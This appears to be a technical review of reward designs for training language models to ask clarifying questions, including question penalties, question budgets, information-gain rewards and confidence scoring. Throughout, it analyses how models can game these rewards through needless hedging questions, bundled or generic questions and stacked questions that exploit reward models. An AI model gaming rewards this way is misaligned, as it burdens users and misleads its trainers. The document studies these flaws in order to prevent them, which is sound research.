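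This may be because of how Song and colleagues built their training examples. They score a correction by its own quality, but a question by the best result among its sampled continuations. Suppose a useless question leads to a quality of 0.6 or 0.8 with equal probability, while answering now gives 0.7. The best of four continuations averages about 0.79, so the question seems to add 0.09. When c = 0, nothing offsets this false gain. A positive c masks it, but averaging the continuations instead of taking the best one would remove it.

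The model averaged exactly 3.00 turns whether c was 0.03 or 0.05, which suggests that it had settled into a routine and wasn't weighing each question. The experiment also can't measure how often the model asks needless questions on clear requests, because the user's concerns are always hidden from the model at the start. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty is a coarse measure of burden, because it counts turns and ignores the mental effort of answering.

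### A price stated in the prompt

Stating the penalty for a question in the prompt lets one model serve users who mind questions to different degrees. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, the prompt gives one penalty for asking a question and another for each word of the answer. The model can answer, ask one clarifying question, or list answers for several readings of the request. Its reward is an F1 score out of 100 minus both penalties. Divided by 100, the question penalties used in training are c = 0, 0.02 and 0.20, with L = 0.

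The researchers sampled many conversations about each request, varying the penalty for asking a question. They grouped these conversations by the model's sequence of actions, such as asking and then answering, and found the sequence with the highest average reward across the request's possible meanings. They then fine-tuned the model on the best conversations that followed this sequence. Averaging over meanings keeps a lucky guess from becoming a training example. The best sequence changes with the penalty, so the training data includes examples where the model asks a question at one penalty and answers the same request at another.

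The ask rates below are for AmbigQA, a set of factual questions, about two thirds of them ambiguous:

| Model | c = 0 | c = 0.02 | c = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted only | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted only | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more as the penalty for asking rose. The trained model asked much less, and at penalties it hadn't seen in training, its ask rate was between the rates for the neighbouring penalties. Terven and colleagues trained models on stated thresholds for abstaining, and those models responded far more weakly. One likely reason is that here each penalty came with its own examples of the best action.

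Individual decisions were less reliable than the totals. When c rose from 0 to 0.20, the best choice between asking and not asking changed for some AmbigQA requests. The trained model made the right change in 45% of these requests, and 49% of all the changes it made were right. On PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial documents, the figures were 62% and 58%.

A stated price could remove the reason to hedge for both films and flights. With L = 0, the prompt would give the user's two thresholds as prices, 0.10 for the film and 0.02 for the flight. But setting these prices requires knowing the thresholds. The researchers supplied the prices themselves and left inferring them from users' preferences or feedback to future work.

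The paper also reports how often the model asked about unambiguous requests, averaged over the three prices. The last column is the measure d′ calculated from these rates, which is higher when a model separates ambiguous from clear requests better:

| Dataset and model | Asks on ambiguous requests | Asks on unambiguous requests | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, prompted only | 66.8% | 64.8% | 0.06 |
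| AmbigQA, trained | 40.3% | 26.5% | 0.38 |
| PACIFIC, prompted only | 18.0% | 4.8% | 0.75 |
| PACIFIC, trained | 42.9% | 20.6% | 0.64 |

On AmbigQA, training cut needless questions by more than half and made the model better at recognising ambiguity. On PACIFIC, the trained model asked clarifying questions about four times as many clear requests and was no better at telling clear requests from ambiguous ones.

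The reward may have favoured some of these questions. The researchers calculated which sequence of actions would, in hindsight, have earned the trained model the highest average reward on each request. For clear requests, that sequence included a question 20.0% of the time on AmbigQA and 15.6% on PACIFIC. Chance inflates these figures somewhat, because the calculation picks the highest of several noisy averages, and a tiny difference can decide the choice when questions carry no penalty. If the model stopped asking about clear requests at c = 0.20, the lower penalties would be the likely cause of these questions, but the published rates for each penalty combine clear and ambiguous requests, so they can't show whether it did.

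### A budget that determines the price

A designer can also set a limit on the average number of questions and let training find the penalty that enforces it. Rajput and Vogelstein (2026) did this in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and programming tasks whose specifications are ambiguous, contradictory or cut short. The model either asks a question or submits code, and its reward is the share of hidden tests that the code passes, so L = 0. GPT-4o mini has the full specification, answers the questions and counts them. A conversation that reaches six turns without code scores 0, so the model gains nothing by stalling.

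The price is a multiplier m that changes after every batch of 32 conversations:

m ← m + 0.1 × (average number of questions − budget)

The multiplier m keeps rising while the model exceeds the budget, and falls towards its minimum of 0 while the model stays below it. With a budget of 0.75, a batch that averages 0.95 questions raises m by 0.02, and one that averages 0.65 lowers it by 0.01. The training algorithm calculates one advantage for passing tests and another for the number of questions, puts them on a common scale, and subtracts m times the second from the first, so m isn't in the same units as c.

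Rajput and Vogelstein trained two models at each of the three middle budgets and tested them on 417 new problems:

| Budget | Questions per problem | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.856 | 0.690 |
| 0.5 | About 0.45 | 0.683 and 0.719 |
| 0.75 | 0.782 and 0.719 | 0.761 and 0.748 |
| 1.0 | 0.859 and 1.072 | 0.778 and 0.764 |

With a budget of 0.75, both models passed more tests than the untrained one, by 5.8 and 7.1 percentage points, and asked fewer questions. The models with budgets of 0 and 0.25 were less accurate than the untrained one and still exceeded their budgets. The model with a budget of 0 never stopped asking during training, and the one with 0.25 averaged 0.417 questions in the test, where nothing enforces the budget.

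Much of the improvement at 0.75 came from better code. When the untrained and trained models each asked one question, the trained models still did 7.1 points better. In one problem, the specification for the area of a triangle mentions its side and its "high". The untrained model asked whether "high" meant height, then submitted the right formula without the function around it and failed every test. A model trained with a budget of 0.5 submitted a correct function without asking.

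Comparing the trained models with one another gives a better estimate of the questions' value. Raising the budget from 0.5 to 0.75 added about 5 points of accuracy and 0.3 questions per problem, a gain of roughly 0.18 per question on the reward's scale. Raising it again to 1.0 added roughly 0.08 per question. If the burden on the user is 0.10 per question, a budget near 0.75 is about right. If it is 0.20, the budget should be no higher than 0.5. These estimates are rough, because two runs with the same budget differed by up to 3.6 points.

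Setting a budget therefore sets the penalty per question indirectly. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which trains agents to decide when to consult a stronger model, conversely treats its fixed penalty per consultation as a budget constraint with a fixed multiplier. With a budget, the designer doesn't have to try many values of c, but the budget doesn't measure how much questions burden the user.

It also depends on the mix of requests. Suppose that 80% of requests are clear and the rest need two questions each. A model that asks only when necessary then averages 0.4 questions per request. With a budget of 0.75, the multiplier would stay at zero until the model also asked one question on about 44% of the clear requests. Below that level, its questions would carry no penalty, so any gain in accuracy would favour asking.

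In this experiment, the model didn't ask more and more questions even when asking carried almost no penalty. With budgets of 1.5 and 2.0, the multiplier stayed near zero throughout training, so the average number of questions must have stayed mostly within the budget even though the model had six turns. The difference from the 5.83 turns in the health conversations may come from the rewards, since Rajput and Vogelstein score the result a conversation reaches instead of the best of several samples. Their training also lasted only 80 batches and penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour, which may have kept it from asking more.

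The benchmark contains only degraded specifications, however. At no budget can the experiment show whether the model over-asks on clear requests.

### Several questions in one turn

When a reward penalizes each turn, a second question in the same message adds no penalty. With L = 1 and c = 0.1, a message must raise the chance of being right by more than 0.05 to be worth sending. If one question adds 0.06, the model still gains by attaching another that adds only 0.001, but the user has to answer both. A strict limit on turns strengthens this incentive, because a model that needs two details and has one turn must ask for both together or guess one of them. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* further encourages bundling by combining its penalty per turn with a bonus for each piece of information that a turn brings out, up to a cap.

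Bundling questions into one message can be useful. In one programming task, the specification didn't give the sort order and broke off in the middle of a rule about duplicates. A trained model asked about both in one message and passed every test, while the untrained model asked only about the order and passed 85%. Many users would prefer one such message to two separate exchanges. Bundling becomes a problem when the extra question carries no charge, so Rajput and Vogelstein charge for each piece of information the model requests and counted this message as two questions.

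Their count treats a request to describe the full behaviour of one thing as a single question, so a model can lose fewer points by replacing several specific questions with a broad one that takes the user much longer to answer.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask When It Pays*, set different penalties for different questions. In their benchmark, a robot has to find a particular object, such as one of several laptops in a building. They warn that if all questions carry the same penalty, an agent can raise its success rate by repeatedly asking for directions. They therefore base the penalty on how much information a reply gives away, setting it at 0.240 for directions and 0.103 for confirming that an object is the right one. These penalties could discourage a model from extracting the answer from a simulated user, but they don't measure the user's effort, and they might steer a model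 from one informative question towards several trivial ones.

Their score also multiplies success by a discount instead of subtracting points, so a failed search scores zero however many questions the agent asked. Asking for directions once reduces a successful search's score to 79%, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success from p to more than 1.27p. At p = 0.75, the question has to add 0.20 to the chance of success, but at p = 0.10 it has to add only 0.027. The required improvement is smallest on the tasks the agent is most likely to fail, where a hedging model would have the strongest reason to ask. Zhao, Lin and colleagues didn't train a model on this score, so whether doing so would produce hedging questions is untested.

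Models can also learn to bundle questions even when turns are unlimited. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists stacked questions among the patterns that models exploited to raise their scores from a preference reward model, in training on both single replies and whole conversations. In the whole-conversation runs, these scores kept rising while results on a separate benchmark improved at first and then declined. A penalty for each question would stop the stacking only if it outweighed the reward the models gain from it.

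## Rewards that pay for what a question changes

A fixed penalty lowers the reward as much for a useful question as for a useless one. A trainer can instead reward each question by how much more likely the user's reply makes the correct answer. A program measures this by calculating the likelihood of the correct answer with and without the reply. If the request was already clear, the reply should not change that likelihood, so the question should get no reward.

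An outcome reward also favours useful questions because it credits the gain in accuracy, q − p. But ordinary GRPO credits a conversation as a whole, so it penalises a good question if the model then answers wrongly and rewards a pointless one if the answer happens to be right. Scoring the question separately avoids both problems.

### How CIGAsk scores a question

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* describes a method of this kind, called CIGAsk. It scores a question by its information gain:

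IG = log P(y* | conversation with the reply) − log P(y* | conversation without the reply)

Here y* is the correct answer, and P is the probability that a reference model gives it. The reference model is frozen, so training never changes it. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. A reply that doubles the probability of the correct answer is worth 0.69 nats.

In one example, a user asks for the operating loss carryforward from a table that covers both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for more context, the user only repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. The CIGAsk model asked which year the user meant, learned that it was 2019, and answered correctly. If the frozen model gave the right figure a probability of 0.45 before that reply and 0.90 after it, the reward for asking about the year would be 0.69 nats, while the reward for asking for more context would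 be about 0.

The logarithm has a convenient property. As before, let r be the chance of picking the intended reading and k the chance of answering correctly once the reading is settled, so that p = rk. If the reply settles the reading and adds nothing else, q = k, and the gain is

log(k / rk) = −log r

The model's knowledge, k, cancels out. For a clear request, r = 1 and the gain is 0, however hard the question is.

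Because of the same property, information gain can reward questions that barely help the user. If r = 0.5, a question's information gain is 0.69 nats whether k is 0.95 or 0.02, but when k is 0.02, the question raises the chance of a correct answer by only 0.01. CIGAsk therefore keeps the outcome reward, an F1 score for the final answer, and adds 0.3 × IG for each question. It limits IG to between −0.5 and 2.0 nats, so one question can add at most 0.6 to the reward or subtract at most 0.15.

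### A bonus for asking at the right time

Information gain gives credit only to questions that the model actually asks. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on about 1,300 example conversations, yet in testing it asked nothing at all. They therefore added a bonus based on labels that mark each training request as ambiguous or clear:

| Request | Model asks | Model answers directly |
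|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Clear | −0.30 | 0 |

The model never sees the label, so it has to judge how likely a request is to be ambiguous. Call that chance u, and suppose for now that the reply doesn't affect the answer. Asking earns 0.30u − 0.30(1 − u) on average, and answering earns −0.30u. Asking is better when

u > 1/3

If a direct answer to a clear request also earned 0.30, the model would ask only when the probability of ambiguity exceeded 1/2. Because that answer earns 0 instead, the threshold is lower, and the model asks about some requests that are probably clear. The threshold falls further if asking about ambiguous requests also improves the answer.

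### Too few questions without the bonus

The researchers tested four versions of the reward on 1,952 questions from PACIFIC, the set of questions about financial documents. GPT-4o played the user, and no version deducted anything for a well-formed question unless it included the bonus. The d′ column is calculated from the two ask rates:

| Reward | Asks on ambiguous requests | Asks on clear requests | d′ | F1 |
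|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome alone | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.45 | 0.683 |
| Outcome and information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.85 | 0.736 |
| Outcome and bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 1.68 | 0.744 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 1.78 | 0.795 |

With the outcome reward alone, the model asked too few questions. It answered more than nine in ten ambiguous requests directly, even though questions carried no penalty and a model that maximised this reward would ask whenever a reply might help. Outcome rewards also led to too few questions in the shopping game.

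The model's starting point probably explains part of the result. GRPO has few questions to reinforce when the model almost never asks any, and the researchers sampled only five attempts per request. Their settings also include a 0.30 deduction for malformed questions. If the outcome-only run kept that deduction, it may have discouraged the model's first clumsy questions.

The bonus fixed the shortage of clarifying questions but raised the ask rate on clear requests about sevenfold, from 3.6% to 26.0%. About 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous. In 1,000 requests with that mix, the full method would ask a clarifying question on about 140 ambiguous requests and 218 clear ones, so roughly six in ten of the requests where it asked wouldn't need a question. Without the bonus, it would ask on about 27 ambiguous requests and 30 clear ones.

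Adding the bonus to information gain more than doubled d′, so the model didn't simply become more willing to ask. Adding information gain to the bonus raised both ask rates, hardly changed d′, and raised F1 in the conversations with a question from 0.700 to 0.768. The model seems to have learned when to ask from the labels and what to ask from information gain.

CIGAsk, which uses GRPO, scales each question's information gain against that of the other questions in the same group, just as GRPO scales the scores of whole conversations. A lone question therefore gets no credit from information gain, and when there are several, their credits add up to zero. This scaling can favour a specific question over a vague one, but it gives the model little incentive to ask instead of answering.

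It also means that questions about clear requests get no reward on average, but individual questions can still be rewarded or penalized. If two such questions have gains of 0.02 and −0.02 nats, which could be noise, the scaling turns these into advantages of +1 and −1.

### How far the CIGAsk results carry over

Every figure for CIGAsk comes from a single training run. In the shopping game, one GRPO run in five behaved quite differently from the others, so the smaller gaps in the table could be due to chance. The ask rate on clear requests also varied irregularly with the size of the bonus. It was 17.5% with a bonus of 0.1, 26.0% with 0.3 and 18.8% with 0.5.

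The same recipe produced far fewer needless questions with other base models:

| Base model | Asks on ambiguous requests | Asks on clear requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.3% | 3.1% |
| Zephyr 7B | 71.2% | 4.4% |

The bonus therefore doesn't necessarily cause needless questions. Gemma may be better at recognising ambiguity in these documents, but the researchers didn't repeat the ablation with it, so nobody knows how often it would have asked questions without the bonus.

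The trained Qwen 7B model also received 500 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from NQ Open, a version of Natural Questions in which the model answers from memory. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of the TriviaQA questions and 9.4% of the NQ Open questions. Some of its requests made sense, such as asking for the year when a user wanted to know who had won an Oscar "this month". But in another case, it only restated a clear question about a gangster in Alcatraz and asked whether that was what the user meant.

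These low rates are evidence against hedging. When the researchers made the model answer everything, its F1 (out of 100) was 56.2 on TriviaQA and 25.9 on NQ Open, so it was often wrong, yet it seldom asked for clarification. Hedging had never raised its reward in training, because the simulated user knew what the request meant but was told that it didn't know the answer and must never mention a figure.

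The quality of the simulated user affected how much the model learned to ask. Ask rates stayed close to the original when Qwen2.5 7B replaced GPT-4o as the user, but with Qwen2.5 3B, the ask rate on ambiguous requests fell to 46.2%. In a check of eight cases, the 3B user's reply matched its intended meaning only once. In one case, it answered a question about the period with fiscal year 2019 instead of the first to second quarter. Such a reply makes the correct answer less likely, so CIGAsk penalises a sensible question.

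### Why the scorer is frozen

The model in training could also score its own questions, which would save the memory needed for a second model. But its probabilities change with every update, so the same question and reply could earn different amounts from one day of training to the next. To see whether this matters, the researchers replaced the frozen model with the current one:

| Scorer | Asks on ambiguous requests | Asks on clear requests | F1 |
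|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| Model in training | 23.3% | 9.8% | 0.607 |
| No information gain | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |

All three runs included the bonus. Scoring with the model in training gave a worse result than leaving information gain out, which suggests that an unstable signal can be worse than none. But each version was run only once, so the size of the harm is uncertain, and two other methods have improved models with a scorer that changes.

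### Scoring the model's next action

CIGAsk needs to know the correct answer to each training request. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, avoid this requirement for the question score by looking at what the model does next. Their method takes the action the model actually took after the reply, and compares its probability with and without that reply:

r_info = average over tokens of [ log π(token | reply) − log π(token | no reply) ]

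The tokens are the pieces of text that make up the action, and π is the current model. Both probabilities also depend on the earlier conversation. The text "No information found." replaces the missing reply. If the user replies "Tuesday" and the model then books a Tuesday flight, the question scores high when the reply made that booking much more likely, and near zero when the model would have made the same booking anyway.

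The score measures influence, whether or not the influence is good. A mistaken reply that sends the model after the wrong flight can earn as much as a correct one. Kong and colleagues therefore combine it with an outcome reward and vary its weight:

weight = β / (1 + e^(σ/T))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome rewards in a group, and β and T are constants. If every attempt has the same outcome, σ is 0 and the weight is β/2, so the model can still learn from the questions even though GRPO has no differences in outcome to learn from. With T = 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers the weight to 0.27β. Kong and colleagues call this weighting a variance gate.

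Early in training with Qwen2.5 7B, groups with equal outcomes made up 31% of groups in a programming task and 76% in τ²-Bench, a set of long customer-service tasks. Across all tests, InfoPO averaged 0.455, compared with 0.395 to 0.410 for three other reinforcement-learning methods. With the question score but no outcome reward, the average was 0.312, not far above the untrained model's 0.267.

UserRL, one of those other methods, is further evidence that training on outcomes can reduce the number of questions a model asks. Conversations became steadily shorter from the start of UserRL training, and Kong and colleagues report that the model often acted before it had enough information. With InfoPO, conversations grew longer and then leveled off in two of the three sets of tasks. In τ²-Bench, where the untrained model already talked too much, they shortened from the start.

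### Generic questions and long replies

A score based on influence invites a simple trick. A broad question such as "Could you tell me more?" may draw a long reply, and a long reply is likely to change the model's next action. Kong and colleagues looked for this in τ²-Bench. They separated questions about a specific detail, such as an order number, from generic ones, and examined the 10% of turns with the highest scores:

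| Measure | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Specific questions among the top turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the top turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average score of a specific question | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average score of a generic question | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Correlation between response length and score | 0.157 | 0.352 |
| Turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

Without the gate, generic questions received more reward than specific ones, and conversations grew longer. With the gate, specific questions received more, even when the researchers compared questions with responses of similar length. So models can gain reward by asking generic questions, but tying the question score to the outcome mostly prevented this here.

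The check doesn't catch questions that are specific but needless. A model could ask for an order number it could have looked up, and the reply would still affect its next action. Kong and colleagues also don't report how often the model asks a question when a request is already complete.

They do prove that information is necessary for success. If a user is equally likely to want any of four things, and the model has to be right 90% of the time, the user's replies must together provide at least 0.95 nats of information about which one the user wants. But a model can collect far more than that and still fail, so the proof doesn't justify rewarding information beyond what the task needs.

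### Scoring what the user wants

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (ICML 2026) uses a third target for its training reward, which measures how much an exchange raises the probability of a written description of the user's goal. A small model, the clarifier, monitors an agent that serves simulated shop and airline customers. After the agent uses a tool, the clarifier can ask the customer a question, and it receives a reward of 0 if it stays silent.

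In one case, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers for grey leather ones in size 10 and pay with a gift card. The customer has already described the shoes but hasn't mentioned the card. The average log-probability of the goal, per token, is −3.26 at this point:

| Question | Log-probability after the reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Do you still want the grey leather sneakers? | −3.32 | −0.05 |
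| How would you like to pay? | −2.62 | +0.65 |

Asking for a needless confirmation therefore scores slightly worse than asking nothing. Because each group includes the option of not asking, training can also push the clarifier to ask less, which CIGAsk's information gain can't do by itself.

The researchers compared several ways to train the clarifier, a version of Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters:

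| Clarifier | Questions per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15.4% |
| Untrained | 4.2 | 14.9% |
| Trained on a judge's ratings of its questions | 2.9 | 13.2% |
| Trained on the goal's probability after the exchange | 2.4 | 12.8% |
| Trained on information gain | 1.3 | 17.8% |

Rewarding information gain led to the fewest questions and the most completed tasks. Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised the average completion rate from 23.6% to 27.3%, with an average of 1.2 questions per task. The gains are small, but there was little room for improvement, since the agent in the table completed only 18.0% of tasks even when the customer explained everything at the start.

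The gap between the last two rows is puzzling. All the questions in a group follow the same conversation, so the goal's probability before the exchange is the same for each. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels that probability if the reward includes it. Leaving it out can therefore matter only if it changes how silence compares with a question. The paper doesn't explain how the version without it scores silence, so that detail or chance may account for much of the gap.

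### A substitute for running the whole task

For some tasks, measuring what a reply changed takes too much computation. A software agent may need 30 steps to attempt a repair, and a trainer would have to rerun the attempt for every set of questions. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) instead estimates in advance which kinds of information matter, and uses the estimates to train a question-asking model called CLARITI.

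They started from 500 real bug reports and had GPT-5 write three incomplete versions of each by removing categories of information. An agent then tried to fix the bugs using 700 of these versions. They estimated each category's contribution from the agent's successes and failures. Details of the error itself, such as an error message, got a weight of 0.340, while links to outside material got 0.065. The margins of error overlap, so the order of the categories is only approximate.

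CLARITI writes all its questions at once, before the agent begins. A judge with access to both versions of the report scores them in four stages:

1. Non-redundancy: the share of questions whose answers aren't already in the incomplete report.
2. Diversity: the share that aren't generic or near-copies of other questions.
3. Answerability: the share whose answers appear in the full report.
4. Relevance: the average weight of the categories they ask about.

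The reward is the average of the four scores, but a set of questions that fails one stage earns nothing and doesn't reach the next stage. The order matters because a redundant question is easy to answer and would otherwise score well for answerability.

The results on 250 incomplete reports were as follows:

| Questions from | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
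| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI, without the answerability stage | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI, without the relevance stage | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| Nobody, but with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI roughly matched GPT-5 in bugs fixed, with a difference of three reports, while asking 41% fewer questions. For a report about stray spaces in a PDF, CLARITI first asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output. GPT-5's questions included one about how the typesetting software handles spaces internally, which the person reporting the bug probably couldn't explain. Without the answerability stage, CLARITI's questions were hardly better than asking none.

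If a report were complete, its short and full versions would be identical. Every question would be redundant or unanswerable, so none would pass all the stages. But Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained and tested only on incomplete reports. In one test case, CLARITI asked nothing while GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions. That is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how CLARITI would treat reports that need no clarification.

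### When the reply supplies knowledge

These methods assume that an informative reply means the request was unclear. A reply can also be informative because the model didn't know the answer. Suppose the reply to a question settles the reading and also contains a hint, which raises the chance of answering correctly from k to k′. The information gain becomes

log(k′ / rk) = −log r + log(k′ / k)

The term −log r comes from the ambiguity, and log(k′ / k) comes from the hint. For a clear request, only the hint term remains, and it can be large.

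Take the islands of Micronesia. Suppose a model gives the right number a probability of 0.05, and a simulated user's mention of islets raises it to 0.40. The gain is 2.08 nats, which CIGAsk would cut to 2.0 and turn into 0.6 points. The question about the financial table, which cleared up a real ambiguity, would earn only 0.21. Even after the deduction of 0.30 for asking about a clear request, the Micronesia question would add 0.30, plus 0.35 for the better chance of a correct answer. (CIGAsk scales the question score separately in training, so adding the points gives only a rough idea of the incentive.)

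A logarithmic reward makes this problem worse, because the same gain in accuracy raises the reward more when the model starts with a lower chance of being correct. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 0.1 to 0.3 adds 1.10 nats, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 0.25.

Measuring uncertainty instead of correctness doesn't help. *CLAIM* (2026) samples several answers before and after a clarifying exchange, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how far the entropy, or spread, of the groups falls. It picks the question with the largest fall for its training data. If a model has five equally likely answers, a reply that leaves only one lowers the entropy by 1.61 nats. The drop is the same whether the five answers come from five readings of the request or from five guesses at one number.

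The methods differ in how exposed they are to this problem:

| Method | What the reply has to affect | Would a hint on a clear request pay? |
|---|---|---|
| CIGAsk | The probability of the correct answer | Yes, unless the deduction for clear requests outweighs it |
| InfoPO | The model's next action | Yes |
| The shop and airline clarifier | The probability of the user's goal | Only if the hint is part of the goal |
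| CLARITI | Information missing from the short report but present in the full one | No, if the report is complete |

Scoring the user's goal is the neatest protection, since "607" isn't part of what a person wants when asking how many islands there are. But it's incomplete, because a customer's goal may include an order number that the agent could find with a tool. Asking the customer for that number would still raise the goal's probability and so earn reward, even though the clarifier's prompt forbids such questions.

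CLARITI has a similar weakness on incomplete reports. One of its categories covers how to implement the repair, and some full reports contain a proposed solution. An agent that understands the bug but can't fix it would benefit from asking about that solution because the task is difficult, even if the request was clear.

Hints can't have contributed much in CIGAsk's own experiments, because the simulated user had no answer to reveal. The 26.0% ask rate on clear requests more likely comes from the bonus's low threshold and from clear requests that look ambiguous. The objection about hints still applies to anyone who uses the same reward with a more knowledgeable simulated user.

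### Separating the hint from the clarification

A label is the most direct remedy, because it lets the trainer deduct points for any question about a clear request. But the deduction has to exceed what the model can gain from a hint. In CIGAsk, one question can add up to 0.6 for information and nearly 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, so a deduction of 0.30 may not cancel that gain. GRIL, the method for incomplete arithmetic problems, deducts 2, which would be enough for one question.

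Labels also help in testing. Some tasks in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) have both a label for whether information is missing and a record of whether the agent succeeded. An evaluator can use both to find tasks that the agent fails even though no information is missing, where hedging should be most common.

A trainer can also apply the reward for a good question only to its wording, not to the decision to ask it. *PCQC* (2026), a method for medical conversations, gives question credit only to the words after the marker "Question:". The marker and everything before it get credit only from the outcome reward, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. An informative reply can therefore improve the wording of later questions without directly encouraging the model to ask more of them. If the replies improve the final answers, though, the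 outcome reward will still encourage asking.

Paired requests would make it possible to measure the hint and subtract it. Suppose a user asks how many islands Micronesia has, which could mean the country or the wider region, and let r = 0.5 and k = 0.10. The paired clear version names the country. The model asks the same question in both cases, and the simulated user gives the same reply, which again raises the chance of a correct answer to 0.40:

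| Version | Chance before the reply | Chance after the reply | Information gain | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.08 | 0.35 |
| Clear | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| Difference | | | 0.69 | 0.05 |

The hint helps with both versions, so subtracting the clear row removes its effect. The remaining information gain is 0.69 nats, exactly the −log r that the ambiguity alone would give. The remaining accuracy gain is 0.05, which equals k(1 − r). With L = 0 and a penalty of 0.10 for asking, the model should answer directly, although the raw gain of 0.35 would have favoured asking.

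To measure how much a question improves accuracy, the trainer makes the model answer before it sees the reply, scores that answer, and rewards the question only for any improvement in the score after the reply. This avoids rewarding a question when the reply only makes the model surer of an answer it would have given anyway. If the correct answer already has a probability of 0.6 and the reply raises it to 1, the information gain is 0.51 nats, but a model that always gives its most likely answer would have been right without asking.

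This comparison doesn't remove the hint on its own, which is why the similar rule used by Zhang and colleagues still favoured the Micronesia question. It also needs either a clear version of the request or a simulated user that can't reveal the answer. Pairs of clear and unclear requests are difficult to make because both versions must have the same correct answer and differ only in the missing detail. CLARITI's training data come close because each incomplete report has a full counterpart, but the model isn't trained on the full reports.

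## Separating confidence from the decision to ask

Penalties for questions and rewards for information both act on the model's choice to ask. A different approach removes that choice from training. The model always answers and states how likely the answer is to be right, and the trainer rewards accurate statements of confidence. After training, a separate program combines the stated confidence with how bad an error or a question would be for the user, and decides whether to show the answer, ask a question or abstain. Because the model never chooses between asking and answering in training, it can't learn from the reward to hedge by asking. The program can also be adjusted for a user's changing needs without retraining the model.

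### A score that favours honest confidence

If the trainer simply rewarded high confidence, the model would learn to claim 95% confidence in everything. A proper scoring rule avoids this by scoring the stated probability against what happened, so that stating the true probability gives the best expected score, whatever that probability is.

The Brier score is the best-known example. Let s be the stated confidence, and let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is (s − Y)², and lower is better. Suppose an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right:

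| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.0900 | 0.4900 | 0.2100 |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.2725 |

Claiming 0.95 confidence helps a little in the seven cases out of ten where the answer is right, and hurts much more in the other three. In general, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (s − p)², where p is the probability that the answer is right and s is the stated confidence. Changing s doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when s = p.

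Many reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between s and Y, the model would lose 0.42 on average by claiming 0.70 but only 0.32 by claiming 0.95, so it would do best by claiming certainty.

### Training the model to report its confidence

A Brier score alone is a poor training reward, because the model can also change p. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 gets a perfect Brier score, while an honest attempt with an even chance of success loses 0.25. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add a point for a correct answer:

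R = Y − (s − Y)²

If the model reports its confidence honestly, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer and an accurate confidence. Some other proper scoring rules don't guarantee this. With the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score, an answer with an even chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the model would do better by giving an answer that is certainly wrong, which gets 0.

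Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy:

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
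| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, with little loss of accuracy. Prompting helped much less. The model trained on the right-or-wrong reward had a calibration error of 0.37, which fell only to 0.34 when it was prompted to analyse its uncertainty.

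Che and colleagues propose the same kind of training as a remedy for the collapse into constant abstention. The training signal for choosing to answer weakens as answers become rare. The signal for stated confidence is proportional to p − s, the difference between the model's probability of being correct and its stated confidence, so it disappears only when the stated confidence is accurate. They also recommend weighting correctness more heavily than the Brier score. With equal weights, the expected reward at accurate confidence is p², which has zero slope at p = 0, so nothing moves the model away from answers that are certain to be wrong.

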